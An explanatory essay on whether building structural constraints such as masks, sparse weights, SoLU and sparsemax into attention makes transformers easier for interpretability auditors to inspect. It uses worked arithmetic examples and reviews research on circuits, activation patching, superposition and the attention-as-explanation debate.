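# Does building structure into attention make transformers easier to audit?

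## How attention works and what an auditor needs to know about it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Attention is the operation that lets the computation at one position in the text use information from other positions. Engineers choose the network's layout, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses in its calculations. Nobody specifies what those weights end up computing.

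An audit of such a model inspects its internals to find which parts produce a behaviour, to check that a claimed mechanism is the real one, or to rule out an influence. Behavioural tests cannot do all of this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that such tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one.

Auditors usually examine a dense model, an ordinary transformer in which nearly all weights and attention weights are nonzero. Some researchers prefer to change the model first, hoping to make it easier to follow. They use the architecture or the training objective to impose a structural constraint, which restricts what the network can compute or how its parts can connect. Judging whether this helps requires some knowledge of what attention computes and what counts as evidence about that computation.

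### Inside a transformer layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in this model). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an older and simpler kind of network. In the attention part, several heads work in parallel, each bringing in information from other positions. The MLP then processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the 2017 model), a nonlinear function sets the negative entries to zero, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original size. The entries of the expanded vector are the layer's neurons. After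 the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

Each head and MLP only adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and all of those outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this sum because it lets an auditor estimate how much each head directly raised or lowered a given word's score.

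Layer normalisation makes it harder to track what each component contributes to the stream. Most language models apply it before a layer reads the stream, subtracting the vector's mean, dividing by its spread, and applying a learned scale and shift. The subtraction, scale and shift can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division can't, because its size depends on everything in the stream.

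Many more neurons also write to the stream than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the ratio is already a hundred to one. The stream's coordinates have no meaning of their own, either. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model computes, so an auditor can't interpret the stream by reading it entry by entry.

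### One head, three tokens

Each head has learned matrices that convert the residual vector at a position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. Stacked over all positions, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Suppose the text is "Mary met John", d is 4, and the query at "John" is (2, 0, 2, 0). With invented keys and values the arithmetic runs as follows.

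| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| met | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| John | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, and divides each by their total, 30.2, so that the weights sum to 1. The head then adds up the values in those proportions: 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33). An output matrix maps this result to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at "John". The head divides the scores by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where the training signal almost vanishes.

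Language models also apply a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The softmax turns this into a weight of exactly zero, so "Mary" in this example can draw only on itself. Any finite score gets a weight above zero, and even "met", which had the lowest score, contributed 9% of the mixture.

An attention edge is a connection in one attention head through which a token position receives information from another. A 100-token prompt gives each head 5,050 edges, counting each position's link to itself, so GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads, has 727,200. In principle, every edge carries some information.

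### Where a head reads and what it copies

Vaswani and colleagues remarked in passing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", but a map of attention weights is at best half an explanation, because it shows only where a head reads. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts that an auditor can study separately. The query-key part, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, determines which positions the head reads from. The output-value part, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it writes based on what it reads. If x_j is the residual vector at position j and A_ij is the attention weight from i to j, the head adds the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j to the stream at position i.

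If the value of "Mary" in the example above were (0, 0), two thirds of the attention would add nothing to the output. Some trained heads do something similar when no earlier token matches. They put their attention on the first token, whose value vector is small, so the attention map shows a strong connection that hardly affects the output.

The split also reveals errors that nobody would guess without looking inside the model. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one matrix links "in" and "at" to "keep" while the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The framework completely accounts for a one-layer model without MLPs, but the expanded output-value matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for a person to keep track of. A structural constraint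 might likewise give an auditor exact equations that are too large to follow.

With two layers, heads can build on each other, and this produces the first of two behaviours that researchers use again and again as test cases. Induction is copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token: after "A B … A", the model predicts "B". It takes two heads:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer writes into the stream at B the information that the token before it was A.
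2. An induction head in a later layer, working at the second A, has a query that matches this information, so it attends to B.
3. Its output-value part raises the logit of B.

The induction head depends on a previous-token head, which the induction head's attention map alone doesn't show. Even in a two-layer model, the first account was incomplete. A later correction to the framework paper reported that a software bug had concealed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head attending to the last several tokens.

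In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. They also argue that these heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. Their evidence is strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but mostly correlational for large models.

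### Features and superposition

A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept and affects what the model does. Researchers usually look for it as a direction in the vector space. An auditor would like each neuron to represent one feature, but a neuron often represents several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

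The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because activity in one feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this happens less when features are rarely active.

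That result comes from toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons responded to a mix of concepts even though the layer had enough neurons for every feature. Providing enough neurons may therefore not be sufficient to make them interpretable.

### Circuits, and how to test them

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. The best-known example is for the other standard test case, indirect object identification. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average,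 and was higher in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, presumably on a stricter criterion.

The circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

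Finding such heads requires intervening on the model. One way is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, its average or its value on another input to see what depends on it. Zero ablation is the simplest version, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting models, warns that zero ablation takes the model outside its normal range by construction. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and used mean ablation instead. They replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats.

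Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris.

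The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. Inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can perform the task alone, noising only one changes nothing, so both appear unused. If the task needs both heads, denoising only one changes nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and corruption method can also change the conclusion.

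GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this work took over.

Matching a model's output is weak evidence for an explanation. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, its 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's score, a gap of 0.46. They call this match faithfulness. A cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, so it did no worse on this measure. To distinguish the two circuits, they removed the same heads from each circuit and from the model, then checked whether the scores still matched. The cruder circuit failed quickly. The full circuit passed most of these tests, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the model's whole original score.

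An auditor needs faithfulness in the wider sense, meaning how well an explanation describes the computation the full model performs, not just whether it reproduces the model's output. The analysis also left out the MLPs, but the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are removed.

### Reading features with a second network

If features lie in superposition, heads and neurons are the wrong units to analyze, however convenient they are. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active entries. People then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

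Feature labels can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts can also learn substantially different dictionaries.

A transcoder is a separately trained replacement for an MLP layer. It approximates the layer's output from its input using a few active features at a time, whereas the autoencoder represents activations at a single point. With transcoders in place, researchers can trace how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the predicted token for a single prompt. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, shows a circuit in the substitute network, so researchers still need to intervene on the original model to test whether it works the same way.

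### Three questions for an audit

Any design that claims to be easier to audit has to help with at least one of these:

- Which components produce this behaviour?
- Is the proposed mechanism the one the model uses?
- Can an auditor rule a given influence out?

Noising and denoising together can show which components matter, though only for the kind of prompt tested. A constraint on attention may make the list of these components shorter and easier to read, but the list can still be wrong.

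The best evidence for a proposed mechanism is a successful prediction about inputs that weren't used to find it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra mention of "John" the share was 0.4%. They could not fully explain the effect, because the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the extra "Mary", which their account did not cover. Auditing games test whole toolkits in a similar way, by having investigators look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

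Ruling out an influence is the hardest of the three in a dense model. An ablation that changes nothing may only mean that another component compensated, and a small attention weight can still carry some influence. A mask is more reliable because it sets an edge to zero on every prompt, but it removes only that edge. If a head at "John" cannot read from "Mary", other heads may still copy the information from "Mary" to "met" in one layer and from "met" to "John" in the next, so the auditor has to show that every such route is closed.

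## Why structure might make a model easier to audit, and why it might not

Structural constraints might make a model easier to audit because engineers can do part of the auditor's work before training begins. *Exciting New Interpretability Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made an early version of this argument about a transformer whose layers minimise a quantity, called an energy function, that its designers had defined in advance. The post called architectures that "essentially give you interpretability for free" a promising research direction. The only person who replied was sceptical, and thought the transformer would do worse on tasks that move a lot of information because it had queries and keys but no values. The commenter also wrote that knowing what each neuron responds to "doesn't help you much when you have ten billion neurons", and would have been more excited about simplified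 models of an AI's reasoning that come with a statement of where they apply.

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) argue for building sparse coding into a language model's architecture from the start. Sparse coding represents each activation with a few active features, and researchers usually apply it to a finished model.

Different structural constraints could help an auditor in different ways. A constraint might remove alternative descriptions of the same computation, let the auditor prove that a connection is missing, or reduce the number of circuits to consider. A design can do one of these without the others.

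### Equivalent descriptions of one head

A head compares queries and keys only through their dot products, and many different sets of queries and keys give the same dot products. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix A and every key by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ, and no score changes:

(Aq) · (A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = q · k

Suppose a head with two channels (entries per query or key) processes "Mary met John", and the query at "John" is (2, 1). Let A have rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so A⁻ᵀ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying by A changes the query to (3, 4), and multiplying by A⁻ᵀ changes the keys as follows.

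| Token | Key | Score | Rewritten key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (3, 0) | 6 + 0 = 6 | (6, −3) | 18 − 12 = 6 |
| met | (0, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | (−2, 2) | −6 + 8 = 2 |
| John | (2, 0) | 4 + 0 = 4 | (4, −2) | 12 − 8 = 4 |

With the original keys, an auditor would probably label the first channel "name" and the second "verb". With the rewritten keys, every token uses both channels and neither label fits. The head behaves identically in both cases, and nothing in the architecture favours the original keys.

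Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that a quantity is a property of the parameterization, not the model, if it changes when the weights are rewritten in a way that preserves what the model computes. This rules out some common measurements, such as the angle between two query vectors. Values can be rewritten in the same way. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that an invertible change to a head's value matrix is canceled by the inverse change to its output matrix.

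The ambiguity can mislead engineers who rank heads by the size of their gradients (how strongly the training error responds to a small change in their weights) and delete the lowest-ranked. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied each head's query weights by a number and divided its key weights by the same number, which changes the gradients but not the predictions. Across 66 audits of text classifiers, a median of one of the top three heads stayed in the top three after this change. In the most extreme pruning test, two equivalent versions of one sentiment classifier each lost 22 heads, four of which differed between the versions. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, close to chance for a choice between two answers.

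Structure can remove some of this freedom. Many current language models encode word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of channels in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that most choices of A then no longer cancel, and those that still do can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head with 128 channels, this reduces the freedom from 16,384 adjustable numbers (the entries of A) to 128. An auditor can then ask what a pair of channels represents, but still not what a single channel represents. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes going further by reformulating transformers to remove the redundant coordinates without reducing what the model can compute.

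But an auditor can also avoid the problem without changing the architecture. Elhage and colleagues study the product W_QᵀW_K instead of separate queries and keys, and this product is the same for every A. Kim's pruning decisions also became consistent once the method either balanced the query and key weights first or directly measured the effect of removing each head.

Fixing the coordinates doesn't make them meaningful. *Beyond Components* uses a standard matrix factorisation to split unmodified attention heads and MLPs into orthogonal singular directions. The name-mover heads from the indirect-object circuit contained several overlapping subfunctions, and some directions remained hard to interpret.

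In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah explains why meaningful coordinates matter by comparing an auditor to a programmer who has only a compiled program. The programmer has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables before any instruction makes sense. Olah considers coherent variables more basic than modularity, because a program whose memory doesn't divide into them is far harder to follow than even a program written as one giant function.

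### What an exact zero rules out

Softmax alone never gives an attention weight of exactly zero, but a permanent mask does, so an auditor knows without running an experiment that the head can't read from a masked position. A zero in a weight matrix likewise removes one connection for every input.

An attention weight of zero is a weaker guarantee when it depends on the text. Some designs keep only the highest-scoring tokens for each query and give the others a weight of zero. A token excluded in one prompt might score higher in another, so the zero is guaranteed only for that prompt.

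Even a permanent zero covers only the direct route. Suppose each token in "Mary met John" carries a single number, and the model has two layers with one head each. In both layers, "Mary" attends to itself, "met" splits its attention equally between "Mary" and itself, and "John" splits its attention equally between "met" and itself. A mask prevents "John" from reading "Mary". Each head adds its weighted average to the stream. Raising Mary's starting number by 1 then has these effects:

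| | Mary | met | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | +2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | +4 | +1.75 | +0.25 |

The change reaches "John" through "met", although both heads have an exact zero between "John" and "Mary". To stop it, the designers would also have to remove the edge from "Mary" to "met" in layer 1 or the edge from "met" to "John" in layer 2. With 12 heads per layer, as in GPT-2 small, 144 pairs of heads could carry information this way, so the designers would have to remove the edge from all 12 heads in either layer 1 or layer 2.

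The causal mask in ordinary transformers already rules out one kind of influence completely. It prevents every head in every layer from attending to later positions, so information can't reach an earlier position from a later one, even indirectly. An auditor can therefore be certain that the last word of a prompt had no influence on the activations at the first. For a new constraint to rule out an influence completely, it would also have to block every direct and indirect route for that influence.

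### Fewer circuits to search

A set of n connections has 2ⁿ subsets, and any of them could in principle be the circuit for a behaviour. In the three-token model, the causal mask leaves six connections per head, or 12 in total, which gives 4,096 subsets. Masking the connection between "John" and "Mary" in both layers leaves 10 connections and 1,024 subsets.

GPT-2 small has 727,200 edges on a 100-token prompt, far too many to check every subset. Search methods instead score or remove components gradually, so removing half the edges reduces their work by something closer to half, even though the number of subsets falls exponentially. It also leaves the auditor fewer connections to explain, which may matter more because explanation takes human time.

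In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues apply this idea to weights. They train models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and then prune whatever a given task doesn't need. The remaining circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few simple connections between them.

When leogao (2025) announced the work in a forum post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale. He presumed that the circuitry for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions" involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Sparse connections make each step easier to follow, but an auditor would still have a lot to read if a behaviour ran through thousands of neurons.

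### Guarantees and tendencies

An auditor can derive a guarantee from a model's architecture, because it holds for every model with that architecture, whatever the weights. A tendency holds only for the models that training usually produces, so someone has to measure it, and may have to measure it again for each new model.

The causal mask guarantees that no token attends to later ones, whereas neurons only tend to correspond to concepts. Olah plausibly attributes this tendency to the MLP's nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes single neurons convenient places to store features, much as a processor with instructions for whole bytes encourages programs to group data into bytes. Even so, many neurons respond to unrelated things.

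Training can also produce structure that the architecture doesn't call for. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, an Anthropic paper, reports that some coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in practice, although in theory none should. It rules out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes, and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalises its updates separately in each dimension. If this is right, an audit method that relied on these coordinates could fail after a change of training algorithm, even with the same architecture.

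A single design can involve both guarantees and tendencies. In a weight-sparse model, the missing connections are guaranteed, but neurons only tend to match concepts. An auditor who knows that two neurons aren't connected still doesn't know whether either of them represents anything recognisable.

### What ordinary transformers may already guarantee

Standard transformers may have more of the useful structure than their critics assume. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a feature by taking a weighted sum of a vector's entries, work well on them. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that this is because the architecture forces features into a form that such probes can read.

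They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the same parameters apply at every position, and that two kinds of component read the stream linearly: the output-value part of each head and the final matrix that produces logits. They call a feature communicable if it has the same value in at least two different contexts and one of these linear interfaces can recover that value. In symbols, there must be a vector φ such that, for every context c,

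φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c))

where h(c) is the residual vector, W is the interface, f(c) is the feature's value and g turns that value into a number. The theorem states that all the information in h(c) relevant to a communicable feature then lies in one subspace, which is the same for every context that expresses the feature.

To prove this, let w = Wᵀφ, so that the interface's reading of the feature is the dot product w · h(c). If two contexts give the same reading, their residual vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" could produce very different vectors, but if the reading of the France feature is the same for both, the vectors must have the same component along w.

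This is less of a discovery than it appears, because a communicable feature is linearly readable by definition. The theorem doesn't establish that the features a model relies on are communicable. In the forum notes *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that people in interpretability often assume features are one-dimensional and linearly represented. Bushnaq also argues that the features a model computes with need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations.

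An experiment in the same paper supports the theory better than the proof does. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output with an MLP. The model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same hidden states was only about 20% accurate. In some runs the model arranged its number representations in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. So a nonlinear output seems to allow representations that a linear probe can't fully read. But this is one small arithmetic task, and 20% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 97 answers.

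They also tested whether a word's own vector can serve as the direction for its feature, so that the vector for "France" would help identify descriptions of France. In Llama 3 8B, the class word matched descriptions of its own class better than those of other classes in 86.0% to 97.6% of heads, depending on the dataset. With no further training, the best single head sorted descriptions into five country classes with 83% accuracy, but into six emotions with only 52%. In GPT-2 small, the best head reached 25% on six classes of animal, not much above the 17% expected by chance. These accuracies are also inflated because the best head was picked for each task.

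If the argument holds, designers don't need extra structure just to make features linearly readable where heads copy them or where the output layer turns them into words. Saurez and colleagues say that features working through the query-key part may not be linearly readable in this way, and they leave open when a subspace narrows to a single direction. Extra structure would therefore help most in the query-key part, which decides where a head reads. Linear readability also doesn't provide exact zeros or a shorter list of circuits, and a probe can pick up a feature that the model never uses. Yao and colleagues say that the vector for reading a feature and the vector for inserting it are different kinds of mathematical object, so success with one isn't enough to show that the other will work.

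There was also a practical case for leaving the architecture alone. In a 2023 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it no longer expected easy solutions to superposition. It chose to extract features from trained dense models with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders.

### Displacement

Constraining one part of a model may cause displacement, the movement of hard-to-read computation to an unconstrained part. This can happen because training rewards accurate predictions however the model computes them. If each attention head can read only one earlier token, for instance, the model can pack more information into each value vector and use the MLPs to separate it. The attention maps would look cleaner, but the MLPs would be harder to follow. The first clear example of displacement came from SoLU, a 2022 activation function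 meant to make neurons easier to understand.

To test for displacement, researchers need to compare the constrained model with a dense model that predicts equally well. They have to inspect the unconstrained parts of both, because attention maps alone can't settle the question. The objection is right about that design if the constrained model's MLP neurons respond to more unrelated concepts, or if the same behaviour takes more MLP features to explain. It is wrong if the explanation of the whole model is shorter than the dense model's.

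### A known operation with unknown content

An auditor can know the mathematical form of a layer's computation without knowing what the computation is about. Xu, Couturier and colleagues show in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* that attention with certain shared weights amounts to a gradient step on an energy function. This describes the layer's computation on every input, but training sets the parameters of the energy function, and the derivation doesn't identify the names, facts or goals those parameters encode. Similarly, the equation for ordinary attention has been public since 2017, but researchers still had to run experiments to find the circuit that identifies indirect objects.

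In a fair test, an auditor would use the derivation to predict how a trained layer will treat new inputs before looking at its activations. Correct predictions would answer the objection, provided that an auditor who knew only the ordinary attention equation couldn't have made them. The objection holds if the auditor has to collect examples and label features just as in a dense model.

### A small circuit that isn't the mechanism

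Pruning keeps enough components to reproduce a task's output, but it can discard others that the full model uses. The circuits that Gao and colleagues obtain by pruning also need to be checked for such omissions, even though their models have few connections before pruning.

Bushnaq suspects that matching a model's outputs becomes a worse test of a circuit as models improve. He suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might barely change its predictions, because the remaining 5% could be enough to predict many common tokens. This conjecture is a reason to distrust a circuit that has only matched the model's output on ordinary text.

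Better evidence comes from making the same intervention in the circuit and in the full model, on prompts not used in the pruning. If the two respond differently, the circuit does not faithfully describe the model. If they agree across many interventions, including ones chosen to make them differ, the objection is much weaker for that circuit.

### The cost in capability

Gao and colleagues report that making weights sparser makes a model more interpretable but less capable. Whether a constraint must reduce capability depends on what it removes. If it removes only equivalent descriptions of the same function, the model can still represent every function it could before, although it may be harder to train or slower to run. Removing connections shrinks the set of functions a model of a given size can compute, so some loss of capability is more likely.

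A loss of capability also complicates the comparison, since a weaker model may be easier to explain just because it does less. Researchers therefore need to compare constrained and dense models at equal prediction error, and measure how much more computing power the constrained model needs to reach it. They would have to do this at several model sizes. If the gap in computing power closes as models grow, that would answer the objection about lost capability, but if it persists or widens, few developers would want to use the constrained models, even if auditors could read them.

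## Early tests: sparse attention weights and the SoLU activation

Sparse attention and SoLU were among the earliest and least disruptive constraints meant to make attention models readable. Sparse attention, introduced in 2016 and generalised in 2019, replaces the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. SoLU, introduced in 2022, replaces the activation function in the MLP. Each changes one formula and can be used without losing much accuracy, so the main doubt was whether they made the models easier to follow.

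Making attention weights sparse helps an auditor only if the weights explain something about the model, and in 2019 two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether they do.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in the 2010s often treated attention weights as explanations. If a model classified a film review as negative and gave most of its attention to "waste", they took that word to be the reason. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption, mostly on recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers in language modeling. These networks read a text in both directions and produced a hidden vector for each word. A single attention layer averaged the vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Each prediction had one attention map, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

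Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Both correlations rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the mismatch, because each of its hidden vectors can depend on every word in the text.

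They then kept the hidden vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but randomly shuffling the weights changed its output by a median of only 0.006. A search found other weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same output. For many texts, similar searches found very different weights that changed a text classifier's output by at most 0.01. One exception was a model that identified diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Changing its attention did change its predictions, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

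Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the second experiment. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. For an average IMDb review, which has 179 tokens, their search could adjust 179 weights while holding a single output steady.

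Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained new models to match the original models' predictions while attending as differently as possible. This was harder because one set of parameters had to work for every text, but it partly succeeded. The new models' attention maps differed from the originals' by more than 0.4 on average, on a scale where the maximum is 0.69, while their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) stayed within 0.01 of the originals'. Making the attention differ further reduced accuracy on three of the four datasets.

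They also checked whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals. They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and made it average its word vectors using weights taken from another model. Its F1 scores depended heavily on where the weights came from:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film sentiment) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
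| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly beat the alternatives on three datasets. The Diabetes comparison is a little unfair, because the model that supplied the alternative weights had an F1 score of only 0.69. The two sets of weights tied on Anemia, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few telltale words that even an adversarial model has to attend to.

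The results of two further controls depended on the task. On the two news datasets, a model that weighted all words equally did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). Attention couldn't explain much there, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starts. The attention maps barely changed on SST but varied a lot on Diabetes summaries without the diagnosis, even though the models weren't trained to produce different maps.

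Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that shows why the model made its prediction, and argued that very different weights with the same output would count as equally good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". If an explanation only has to be plausible to people, a second one doesn't refute the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention should hesitate.

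An auditor wants a faithful explanation, and neither paper shows that attention provides one. Jain and Wallace intervened on the model and found that its output often doesn't depend on which hidden vectors the attention layer selects. But that is expected if every hidden vector contains much of the text, and it is little help in identifying which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained separate models to attend differently, but two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so the second model's attention map doesn't show that the first model's map is wrong about the first model. And a simple network can benefit from the original model's attention weights because they track informative words, whether or not the original model relied on those words.

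*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the debate argued mainly from experiments, most of them on small recurrent networks. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists later attempts to repair attention maps with extra training objectives, sparse weights and corrections for the size of the vectors that attention combines. It also repeats a question from the debate about why researchers should worry whether attention is faithful when other measures of word importance already exist.

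Researchers remain cautious about inferring from attention weights what information a model uses. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why language models break instructions not to mention something, calls attention weights "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use". In its experiments, the share of attention on the forbidden term was 0.011 when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it followed it. Researchers who look for circuits still use attention maps to form hypotheses, but they test those hypotheses with interventions such as activation patching.

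### Sparsemax and entmax

Jain and Wallace hoped that sparse attention would do better, because a model that selects a few inputs and ignores the rest makes the selected ones responsible for its output. A suitable function already existed. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, had defined sparsemax as the set of weights closest to the raw scores:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises ‖p − z‖², where the entries of p are at least 0 and sum to 1

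Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing τ so that the weights sum to 1. Take the scores (1.2, 0.8, 0). If all three tokens kept some weight, τ would be (2.0 − 1)/3 = 0.33, but this would make the third weight negative. If only the first two keep weight, τ is (2.0 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0). Softmax gives (0.51, 0.34, 0.15) for the same scores, so the third token still gets some attention.

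Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed the two functions in one family, called entmax. Its parameter α controls how readily zeros appear, and each weight is

[(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊ raised to the power 1/(α − 1)

where the subscript + means that negative values become zero. Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and the function approaches softmax as α approaches 1. A popular choice is 1.5, which halves the scores, subtracts τ and squares what remains.

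| Function | Score 1.2 | Score 0.8 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

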